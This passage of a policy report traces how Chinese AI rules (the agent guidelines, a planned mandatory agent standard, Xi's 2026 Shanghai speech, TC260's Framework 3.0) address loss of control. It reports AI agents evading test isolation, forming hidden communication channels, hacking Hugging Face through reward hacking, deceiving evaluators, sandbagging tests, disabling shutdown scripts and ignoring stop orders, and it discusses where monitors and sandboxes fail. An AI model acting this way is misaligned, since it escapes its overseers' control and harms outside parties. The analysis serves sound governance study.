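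The think tank could rank loss of control below other risks without dismissing it, since a government can reasonably put likely harms first and still prepare for a less likely catastrophe. Other experts close to the security services took the danger more seriously. In an interview that autumn, Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, named two global risks, loss of control over advanced AI and misjudgment between great powers. Concern about runaway AI therefore extended beyond the people who write standards, though not everyone who advises the state shared it.

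The objection is convincing about China's leaders. The framework contains no evidence that Xi or the Politburo ranked loss of control above economic growth, and Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave more weight to development in both rhetoric and practice. But their prediction about standards does not depend on the leaders' personal views. Officials and experts below the top leadership had shaped much of China's earlier AI regulation, and the same kinds of people wrote Framework 2.0. They could begin drafting a standard on circuit breakers or human approval without political support beyond the general line Xi had already approved.

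## Laws, agent rules and Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, October 2025 to August 2026

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

In Framework 2.0, TC260 could only recommend that people keep control of AI. Six weeks later, on 28 October 2025, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had a chance to make this a legal duty when it passed the first amendment to the Cybersecurity Law since the law took effect in 2017. The amendment came into force on 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the new Article 20 as the law's first article specifically about AI.

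Under Article 20, in a translation published by the University of Hong Kong, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, promotes data resources and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision". The state also promotes the use and "healthy development" of AI. The article does not require any company to test a model, keep a person in charge of it or report an accident, and it does not mention loss of control.

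Concordia AI notes that legislators put the article in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes general state actions, and concludes that it creates no binding obligations for AI developers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly finds in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* that the amendment sets policy goals for AI without changing network operators' obligations.

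The amendment also increased fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Since legislators were willing to put more pressure on companies, their choice to give AI only a statement of policy looks deliberate. They did not necessarily dismiss the danger. Caixin describes a turn towards regulating AI sector by sector, and Concordia AI sees a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Either approach would leave detailed duties to later rules.

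Article 20 could make those rules easier to write, because a department can now cite a passage specifically about AI as legal grounds for a new duty. The Chinese text, which Jin Xin (2026) quotes on the news site Huanqiu, contains the term *anquan jianguan* (安全监管), or "safety supervision". The Central Committee had used the same term in the Third Plenum decision fifteen months earlier. The University of Hong Kong expects companies to face requirements for safety assessments, algorithm filing and ethical review. But it is uncertain whether a sentence about what the state promotes could support a duty to keep control of a model, and an agency could cite the same sentence to justify more work on content.

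### Targets for 2027 and 2030

The amendment took effect at the start of the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2026 to 2030. Xi later told a foreign audience that the plan would bring "immense opportunities" and immediately went on to discuss the growth of China's AI industry. Local governments have written their own AI plans for the same years, with more precise goals.

Chongqing published its AI development plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), on 31 July. By 2030 the city wants its core AI-related industries to exceed 250 billion yuan and adoption of new AI devices and agents to pass 90%. It also wants a "basically sound" (基本健全) safety governance system and regulatory framework. Superiors can check the growth goals against figures, but local officials could declare the safety goal met after publishing a few rules.

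The State Council had already set a similar national target, which is better evidence of national priorities than one city's plan. In August 2025 the council called for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

### What the review of generative AI tests

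China already checks generative AI models before the public can use them, through standards a company must meet when it files a model with the CAC. Much of the testing uses a required question bank. Testers put questions to the model and judge whether its answers fall under any of 31 listed risks, the first of which is political content. Tech Jacks Solutions describes specific pass/fail thresholds. The review therefore examines the text a model produces, and largely whether the authorities would object to it.

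This system can delay products. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and they released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to CNA. The delay is good evidence that companies will wait when the regulator wants them to, but much weaker evidence of official concern about runaway AI, because, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, regulation in those years dealt mainly with filing, content and data.

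In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 told developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The warning appeared in a document on the safety of generative AI services, which became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. However, AI Safety in China found that the standards finished in 2025 did not cover frontier risks. The national standard gave official weight to the document's requirements on content but not to its warning about self-copying AI.

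On that account, no required test matches the warning. The question bank would also be a poor way to test for what the warning describes. A model's answer about how to deceive someone doesn't show whether it would deceive the tester to complete a task, and a written answer can't show whether it would copy itself if it had access to a server. To find out, a tester has to give the model tools and a goal and watch what it does, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did in its 2025 study of self-replication.

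The drafters may have left the warning out because they had no agreed way to test for it. National standards need requirements that a company can meet and an inspector can check, and "watch for deception" is not such a requirement. The Shanghai experiment came out only in the summer of 2025, too late to influence a standard that took effect that autumn. Because this explanation is plausible, the omission is poor evidence that officials thought the danger wasn't real. Whatever the reason, a company can pass the review without knowing whether its model would copy itself.

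The guidance for accidents after release has a similar gap. TC260's guide on emergencies in generative AI services divides incidents into three types: harmful content, loss or corruption of data, and cyberattacks on the service. According to Concordia AI, TC260 counts a model that shares hacking techniques as a content problem. A model that copied itself to another machine without an attacker's help would not clearly fit any of the three types.

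Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an American institution's account of the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai, similarly found that regulators remained focused on information security and political content, and paid less attention to catastrophic misuse or to AI moving beyond human control. The account relies partly on conversations, which can miss work that officials do not discuss with foreigners. But it agrees with the published standards, which companies have to satisfy.

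### The agent guidelines of May 2026

Agents raised a control problem that regulators could not handle by reading a chatbot's answers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the open-source agent OpenClaw had helped make agent safety a national concern, drawing responses from the cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials. On 8 May 2026, the CAC issued guidelines on agents with the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the economic planner, and the industry ministry.

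In its published answers to reporters, the CAC called the guidelines a "concrete measure" for carrying out the "AI+" initiative, the State Council programme for spreading AI that contains the 70% target. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) also presented them this way. But in the same answer, the CAC also quoted Xi's 2025 study-session remarks on monitoring, warning and emergency response. It could cite both as authority because the guidelines cover both promotion and control.

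#### "Operational loss of control"

The phrase that attracted foreign attention appears in an item on the security of agents themselves, at the end of a list that otherwise covers attacks, leaks and software flaws. The three agencies want research on measures including encryption, attack detection, permission management and behavioural controls. Most of these would help against a hacker or thief, but permission management and behavioural controls would also limit what the agent can do.

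In its answers to reporters, the CAC used a slightly different term, "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控), and listed it with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. It attributed all three to the "high autonomy and elevated permissions" of agents. This explanation is broader than the list in the guidelines, because an agent with too much freedom can do harm even if nobody attacks it. But the CAC's examples were products that people already use: phone assistants, digital "stewards" on devices, and agents running in the cloud.

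Loss of control therefore most likely means malfunction here. The officials did not describe an agent that seeks power or resists shutdown. The distinction is not sharp, though, because an agent that escaped would probably also have to exceed its permissions, and better permission controls could make both harder. The three agencies also refer twice to "systemic" risks without defining them.

#### Detecting and stopping bad behaviour

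The guidelines call for better ability to "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from" non-compliant agent behaviour, in the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. Recovery, the last step, is easy when an agent has deleted a file that has a backup. It is much harder when the agent has sent confidential data to a stranger, and it may be impossible when a copy of the agent is running on a machine that the owner cannot reach.

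The Chinese text is weaker than the word "require" in press reports suggests. The sentence has no subject and appears in an item about software tools for building agents, in the part on laying foundations for development. It reads as a research goal for the industry, and a developer that failed to improve its detection tools would not break any rule in the guidelines.

"Non-compliant" (非合规) also covers more than dangerous autonomy. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the agencies want agents to follow the law and "mainstream societal values" and not to spread harmful values. A company could reasonably claim to have followed the guidelines by building a detector that stops an agent from posting forbidden political content, even though the detector might not stop an agent from quietly giving itself new permissions.

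#### The user's final say

The guidelines divide decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. Users have the right to know about the decisions an agent makes alone and keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. An agent must not go beyond what its user has authorised.

This provision is more useful than Framework 2.0's general call for human control at "critical stages", because it requires someone to sort decisions in advance. Geopolitechs lists practical questions this raises, such as whether an agent may make a payment, delete a file, approve a loan or control industrial equipment. The guidelines do not answer these questions or explain how a user can have the final say over a decision the agent has already made alone. The final say presumably means a right to stop or reverse the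 action, which works for a hotel booking but not for an email already sent.

Giving users the final say also protects mainly against agents that disobey them. It doesn't help if the user wants to do harm, a risk the agencies cover separately with measures against fraud and automated attacks. Nor does it help while a model is still in a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026, for example, had no customer who could have overruled them.

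#### Lighter and heavier supervision

The provision most likely to affect companies covers sensitive sectors and key industries, where the cyberspace authorities and relevant regulators are to decide which uses of agents to permit, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. It assigns this work to named types of agency, which the Central Committee's 2024 clause on AI safety did not do. But the regulators must act under existing laws, rules and standards, so the guidelines alone do not give them a new penalty.

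For office work and entertainment, companies are to assess their own compliance, report information and follow the rules of the platforms they use. Classifying agents by sector makes sense for ordinary accidents, since a mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a game, but less for escape. A highly capable agent sold for office work would receive light supervision, although its ability to copy itself or break into other systems would not depend on the sector. The grading scheme in Framework 2.0 had a similar weakness, although TC260 did include a system's intelligence as a factor.

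Geopolitechs says the guidelines do not centre on catastrophic risk, unlike many American discussions of AI safety. It says many Chinese experts think that scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", and that people can always impose firm limits through computing quotas, spending caps, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. Geopolitechs summarises the resulting policy as "deploy first, govern along the way".

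The experts' argument is reasonable for most agents now on sale, which depend on accounts and servers that somebody else controls. But it assumes that limits on access will hold. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is the kind of firm limit the argument relies on. The incident does not show that Kimi K3 could have kept running outside the test, but it is a reason not to treat access controls as a complete answer.

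The state acted much more firmly that spring on who should own an AI agent developer. Just over two weeks before the guidelines came out, Chinese officials blocked the foreign acquisition of Manus, an agent firm, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as a strategically sensitive industry. The order had immediate costs for the companies. Control over ownership is closer to the older, national meaning of "controllable" than to human control over a machine.

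### A mandatory standard for agents, and no general AI law

A binding rule on agents is most likely to come from a standard that officials had only begun to draft by the summer of 2026. On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) approved work on 29 mandatory standards. The first is "Basic security requirements for agent applications" (智能体应用安全基本要求). Most of the others update older rules for machines such as saws and air compressors.

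The standards authority allowed 18 months for the agent standard, longer than for anything else on the list. The drafters still have to write the text, collect comments on it and put it through technical review. If they keep to the schedule, they will finish around the end of 2027. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that the agent standard would be the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world.

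The CAC is in charge of the project, and TC260 will manage the work. The three drafting organisations named in the notice are the telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre, which also organised the drafting of Framework 2.0. None of the three is mainly a developer of frontier models, though other companies may join later. Some of the same people may work on both documents, so the framework's ideas about circuit breakers and human decisions could plausibly end up in the standard.

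The title refers to agent "applications", so the standard may cover products in use and leave out agents that a company is still training or testing. The title also includes the word *anquan*, which could refer to harmful content, hacking or escape. The agency translates it as "security" in its own English title. This standard is the only one of the 29 for which the agency ordered an English version, which would help foreign companies comply and make the standard easier to promote abroad.

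A TC260 report on agent security gives a better idea of what may go into the standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems, including data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also included limits on an agent's autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms", which Concordia AI took as a sign of some concern about human control. TC260 proposed eight new standards and prioritised six of them for the next one to two years. The first of the six sets out a general security framework for agents.

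If the mandatory standard limited agents' autonomy and required a means of intervention, and regulators enforced it, developers would for the first time have a legal duty aimed directly at keeping people in control of agents. Drafters could instead keep only the provisions on data leaks and hacking, which are easier to test. The omission of TC260's February 2024 warning is a reason to expect this narrower standard. A better reason to expect the broader one is that agents' behaviour is now the main subject, so it would be harder to leave out than a single warning in a document about chatbots.

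On 26 June 2026 the authorities released seven guidance documents, which have no legal force, on how agents identify, find and communicate with one another and use tools. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the authorities plan to make identity codes for agents mandatory after pilot tests. These codes would help investigators find out whose agent had caused an accident and help the owner stop the agent. They would be less useful if an agent had made an unregistered copy of itself.

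TC260 also issued guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database entry *China*. Later that month, TC260 published draft security requirements for agents that interact with each other and with outside tools, and accepted comments until 12 August. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) says the draft is similar to the newly approved project for a mandatory standard and, if adopted, would extend Chinese rules beyond content and training data.

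| Text | Stage by August 2026 | Legal force | Provision closest to loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January | A law, but with no AI duties for companies | Risk monitoring and safety supervision by the state |
| Agent guidelines | Issued in May | Guidance | "Operational loss of control"; the user's final say |
| Documents on connecting agents | Issued in June | Guidance; identity codes may become mandatory | Identity codes |
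| Guide on interaction between agents | Comment period over | Practice guide, still a draft | Security of links to other agents and tools |
| Agent application standard | Drafting approved in June | Mandatory once in force | Not yet settled |
| General AI law | Under study | None | Not yet settled |

A general AI law was further away. China Policy reports that the State Council, in its legislative work plan for 2026, called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses. The official plans in 2025 had shown no urgency. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Research comes before drafting, and Sun's remark did not cover the law's scope or timing.

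Officials acted faster on other AI risks. In the same period they banned AI partners for minors, according to the title of a Concordia AI newsletter. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes measures on human-like AI, agents and ethics that came together in July 2026 as a move from broad principles towards detailed rules. Human control had been in official texts since 2021, but emotional dependence on chatbots, a newer subject of Chinese policy, led to a ban first. Regulators could identify the users at risk and the product that harmed them, but for an AI that escapes its developer, they would first have to decide which models are dangerous and how to test them.

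### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that he had never attended the annual event before. The conference was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance, and Xi was photographed with heads of state and government and leaders of international organisations, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

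The official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is mainly about international cooperation and access to AI. Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years and said China would help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. He gave roughly equal space to four principles for AI, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance.

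In the second principle, Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These systems should prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American restrictions on technology.

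Human control is one clause in one of the speech's four points, so the Straits Times heading saying that Xi had put it "at centre" is too strong. Much of the speech's wording was old. The demand for human control came from Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and the list of monitoring, warning and emergency response came from the 2025 study session.

In Shanghai, Xi gave monitoring and emergency response a new purpose, keeping AI under human control. In 2025 he had said these measures should keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" can refer to a country's control over its own technology, but the new phrase is much harder to read that way. The speech also went well beyond his remarks at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in autumn 2025. According to Concordia AI, he asked there only for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction".

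Near the end of the speech, Xi said that as AI advances more quickly, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). He did not define "loss of control" (*shikong*) or give an example. In the same sentence, he also spoke of keeping AI development on a beneficial course and regulating it precisely, so he could have meant loss of control over the technology in general, including its misuse by people.

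Xi's speechwriters probably knew TC260's framework or worked from material by people who did, because the speech uses similar vocabulary. "Preventing loss of control" is half of the principle that TC260 added to the framework in September 2025, and the other half, "trusted application", resembles Xi's "trusted tool". His "inherent" and "secondary" (衍生) risks also match two of the framework's three classes of risk, though this report translates the second as "derivative". In the framework, loss of control includes an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power, which makes it more likely that the speech was meant to cover this danger too. The speech is still only indirect evidence of what Xi himself believes, since officials write most of a leader's speech.

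The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, chose the stronger interpretation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which says that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair inference, because there would be no reason to prevent something that could not happen. But Xi did not describe an escape, and MIRI used the quotation as evidence that China was willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to choose the more alarming reading.

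In the speech, Xi addressed his demand for human control to "all countries". When discussing China's own policy, he instead returned to the older slogan that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He did not mention the agent standard approved three weeks earlier, give any ministry a task or set a date for an AI law.

This limits what can be concluded about domestic policy from the speech. But officials look to the general secretary's words for permission as well as orders, and a drafter who wants a rule on shutting down agents can now quote him on loss of control. Sun's statement about speeding up research on AI legislation came the following month, but it is not evidence that the speech changed the timetable, because the State Council had already called for faster work in its plan for the year.

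## The third framework, September 2026

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Four days before Xi's speech in Shanghai, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing finished breaking into another company's computers. When Xi spoke, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, so the speech was not a reaction to the attack. The third edition of TC260's framework came out on 14 September 2026, late enough to take account of the attack.

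OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill in an environment cut off from the internet, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, summarises OpenAI's technical report on what followed. Around May, the agents began leaving one another messages in a service that manages software packages. From 8 July they used an undisclosed flaw in that service to reach the internet. They found login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, and between 11 and 13 July they took over part of its systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded data from four private code repositories. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the American research organisation METR found that about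 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had set up a channel to communicate with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI explained the episode as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for answers elsewhere. People also missed chances to stop them. A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July staff learned that agents had seized administrator rights over the package service, but did not understand why the messages between agents mattered.

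The incident falls between two of the meanings of *shikong*. It looks like a malfunction because the agents were trying to get a better test result, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve power-seeking. But they also escaped their confinement and acted against outsiders without anyone's permission. A United Nations scientific panel made the case the subject of its first thematic brief on 21 September. According to the summary in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), by the local Chinese broadcaster Qingzhou Radio and Television, the agents also deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

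Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, warned on 1 September about models leaving their test environments. On 13 September, the day before the framework's release, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article about the danger from American models. That emphasis suits a ministry that deals with foreign threats. If the danger is American, China needs stronger network defences and more technology of its own, but Chinese developers have little to change. They need the same precautions as OpenAI if any sufficiently capable model might break out of a test.

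Research on Chinese models supports the second view. Reuters examined more than 200 documents for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one simulated business tender, agents built on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities and kept lying when told to try again. Most of the studies and evaluations were controlled experiments, often designed to provoke failures, and Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself.

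That finding is hard to reconcile with a Financial Times report relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يخرج عن السيطرة*, which lists Moonshot with Anthropic and Meta among the companies that found evidence of agents breaking into outside systems during tests. The two reports may define an escape differently, since an agent can reach somebody else's server without surviving there independently. On either account, the minister's focus on American models leaves out part of the problem.

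### Who released the framework

TC260 released Framework 3.0 in Jinan at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government", which again overstates the framework's rank. The official notice, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes it as a TC260 document prepared under CAC guidance.

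The national computer emergency response centre organised the 2025 edition. The notice for the 2026 edition lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support as drafters, along with research institutes and companies it does not name. The CAC centre's role makes it harder to treat the text as the opinion of outside experts whom the regulator merely tolerates.

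The notice is otherwise as bland as its predecessor. It reports that TC260 has updated its list of risks and mentions "safe and controllable" AI, but it doesn't mention loss of control, recursive self-improvement or models that don't stop when told to.

### Recursive self-improvement in the preface

In the preface, TC260 writes that models can plan longer tasks and remember more, agents have reached phones and offices, and AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It then describes two resulting dangers: a jump in automated cyberattacks and the spread of risks from computer networks into the physical world.

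The third framework then includes a sentence that has no counterpart in the accounts of earlier editions. It says that, "taking a longer view" (更深远地看), AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively (自我递归提升). It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this evolution will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

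Gao Wen and his co-authors warned about recursive self-improvement in a scientific paper in 2021, five years before the idea appeared in a document issued under the regulator's guidance. Recursive self-improvement also provides a possible cause for the sudden leap in intelligence that Framework 2.0 described but did not explain. If AI systems improved in this way, a framework updated every September would soon be out of date.

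The third framework says the trend "has already appeared" (已显现), whereas both previous editions placed uncontrollable AI in the future. But it treats the loss of control itself as an open question, and it means control over the course of the technology rather than over a particular machine. A country could lose that kind of control even if every individual system still obeyed its operator.

The call for "attention and vigilance" also requires very little of anyone. A concrete response could require laboratories to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, or to notify the authorities before letting a model train its successor. No heading in the framework's table of contents refers to recursive self-improvement. The sentence is good evidence that the drafters knew of the concern and were willing to publish it, but it provides little evidence that they had decided on any response.

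### The principle on preventing loss of control

TC260 kept the 2025 framework's fifth principle and its title, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", but the text now begins with agents. TC260 calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as loss of control of agent behaviour" (智能体行为失控等突出风险), then for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and finally for AI to remain under human control at all times. The second half of the text closely follows Xi's July speech.

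Hong Yanqing had linked the 2025 principle to human survival. The new wording is more manageable for regulators, because an inspector can examine an agent's permissions and records today but has no agreed way to inspect a hypothetical system that threatens humanity. But "agent behaviour" can easily be read as covering only the ordinary malfunctions already addressed in the May 2026 guidelines.

The chapter still covers the larger danger, in broad terms. The first principle, on being tolerant and prudent, calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), as well as to individual rights, the public interest and national security. The chapter's opening paragraph also calls for research on consensus norms for responding to "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. Both phrases could include an engineered epidemic as well as runaway AI, and research on norms is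 several steps short of a rule.

### Deception, shutdown and escapes from tests

Framework 3.0 treats several parts of the loss-of-control problem as faults that models already display. It lists "behaviour departing from expectations", which includes deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions, fourth among the model risks, after invented output, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks through malicious instructions.

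The box under this entry begins with the models that disabled a shutdown script. TC260 adds two other kinds of example from industry reports:

- Some models that detected an evaluation deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to obtain a more favourable result.
- Models seeking higher test scores exploited flaws in their environment, broke through its isolation and invaded real systems outside.

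The last example matches the Hugging Face incident in every detail, though the box names neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part on 21 July, so TC260 added the case to the framework within eight weeks. National standards take far longer, and this speed is one advantage of a non-binding text. The drafters attribute the behaviour to "some models" (个别模型) without giving their nationality, and classify it as an inherent risk of the technology. Chen Yixin's emphasis on American models does not appear in this passage.

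After the examples, the framework says that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control a system's operation, their ability to interrupt it, and the validity of safety evaluations. The last may be the most awkward for a regulator, because China's existing reviews depend on testing a model before the public uses it. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and the company may be as misled as the government.

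The framework also describes agents that attack computer networks without being told to. While pursuing a legitimate task, an agent oversteps the rules, "spontaneously" forms an intention to attack (自发生成网络攻击意图) and carries it out. The framework says that in severe cases this could cause widespread incidents without warning. A second box gives an engineering explanation. People give agents access to networks, programs and files, and if the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. The box cites tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broke out of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

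This explanation requires only an agent with a goal, useful tools and poor supervision. The agent does not have to be conscious or hate its makers, which makes the danger easier for a sceptical engineer to accept than the first edition's scenario of a self-aware system seizing power.

TC260 placed its passages on models that resist their operators outside the section headed "agent safety risks". The four entries in that section cover the abuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and faulty or stolen memory. In most of them, the risk comes from bad design, changed conditions or an outside attacker.

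### The wording across three editions

In the summary of risks at the start of the second chapter, TC260 writes that AI may "even" break away from human control (甚至可能出现脱离人类控制). It puts this risk in the derivative class, along with effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The official English contents page calls that class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so the different English words in Xi's speech and in discussions of the framework do not indicate different risks.

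| | Framework 1.0, 2024 | Framework 2.0, 2025 | Framework 3.0, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | None on human control | "Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" | The same title, with loss of control of agent behaviour as a prominent risk |
| Danger described | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models deceive evaluators, resist shutdown and break out of tests; AI may break away from human control |
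| Cause | Fast progress in AI | An unexplained leap | Recursive self-improvement; models pursuing a task by forbidden means |
| When | "In the future" | "In the future" | Behaviour already reported; wider loss of control still a possibility |
| Class of risk | Application, under ethics | Derivative | Inherent for deception and shutdown; application for autonomous attacks; derivative for breaking away |

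By 2026 the subject had spread from a single risk entry to the preface, the principles and all three classes of risk.

Some of this growth would have happened regardless of officials' views, because laboratories published far more about deception and shutdown between 2024 and 2026, and a competent list of AI risks had to cover both. The spread across classes is more telling. TC260 had stopped treating loss of control as a single remote event and divided it into faults of the model, harmful acts by agents and a possible result for humanity. Engineers can work on the first two without resolving disagreements about the third.

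### Grading an invented agent

Appendix 1 covers risk grading. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports five levels, as in 2025, with detailed rules for each industry. The body of the framework also keeps the three factors of setting, intelligence and scale of use, followed by "等", which leaves room for others.

Suppose that a company sells an agent that buys medicines for hospitals. It checks stocks, predicts demand, compares suppliers, places orders and pays.

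The setting would raise the grade, because a wrong order could leave patients without a drug. The agent's intelligence might be middling, since it can plan a purchase over several weeks and use half a dozen tools but cannot find new flaws in software. If three hospitals use it, the scale is small and staff could return to ordering by telephone within a day. A health regulator might reasonably judge the risk "considerable", the middle level in SESEC's translation.

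If 3,000 hospitals then adopt the agent, the same software carries a different risk. One error could cause the same shortage across the country, or drive up prices when every copy orders from the same supplier. The grade might rise to "major". It might also rise if the company replaced the underlying model with one capable of advanced hacking, even if only three hospitals used the agent. The hospitals might not notice, since the product's name and screen would be the same. The agent therefore has to be graded again after a change of model, as well as before the first sale.

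The scheme fits this agent well because the agent has a sector, customers and a regulator who understands medicines. The July incident shows a weakness already visible in the 2025 scheme. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model with no customers, so only the intelligence factor could have given it a high grade.

A model could receive too low a grade on the intelligence factor by deliberately performing worse in tests, a problem that follows from the framework's box on deceptive models. This is unlikely to matter for a hospital purchasing agent, but it would matter most for the most capable models. To grade those, a regulator would need evidence besides test scores, such as the computing power used in training or records of the model's behaviour at work.

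### An agent's life from identity to retirement

Appendix 2, a risk management framework for agents, takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists the stages that TC260 covers: design, deployment, instruction input, planning, tool use, memory, output and deactivation. OhmyNews picks out four requirements and compares them to a personnel department's work with an employee, from hiring to departure, which helps to explain their order. These requirements can be applied in turn to the medicine-buying agent.

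#### Identity

Each agent should receive a unique identity. Without one, the hospital's records might show that a pharmacist placed an order when the agent placed it through the pharmacist's account. Fu Shan of CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, says in the Science and Technology Daily article *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (Cui, 2026) that if nobody can tell a user's actions from the agent's, it is hard to give the agent its own limits, undo its work or investigate an accident. China already has a guidance standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, that companies can build on.

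#### Least privilege

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. The purchasing agent should be able to read stock levels and pay approved suppliers, but not read patients' records or open a new bank account. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, gives the example of a customer service agent that should only look up orders but issues a refund because its permissions are too broad.

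Huxiu argues that when one agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent should never have wider permissions than the first. Otherwise the purchasing agent could ask a finance agent to do what the hospital had forbidden the purchasing agent to do. Huxiu also argues that permissions should expire when the task ends.

#### Human approval

High-risk operations need a person's approval. For the purchasing agent, these might include an order above a certain sum, a payment to a new supplier or the cancellation of an essential drug. The hospital should draw up this list in advance, because a pharmacist who has to approve 400 routine orders a day will soon approve them without reading them.

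Cui reports a case that shows how an agreed requirement for approval can fail. In February 2026 a company executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the software compressed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Several orders to stop had no immediate effect, and the executive had to shut down the computer by hand.

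This agent had lost the rule, which existed only in the text the model was reading, and was not resisting its owner. A safer design puts the check outside the model. Huxiu describes a separate control layer that examines each action before a tool carries it out, and calls the model's own alignment a soft constraint by comparison. With this layer, the mail program would still wait for a click even if the agent lost the instruction. The layer would also help against a deceptive model, provided the model could not alter it.

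#### Retirement

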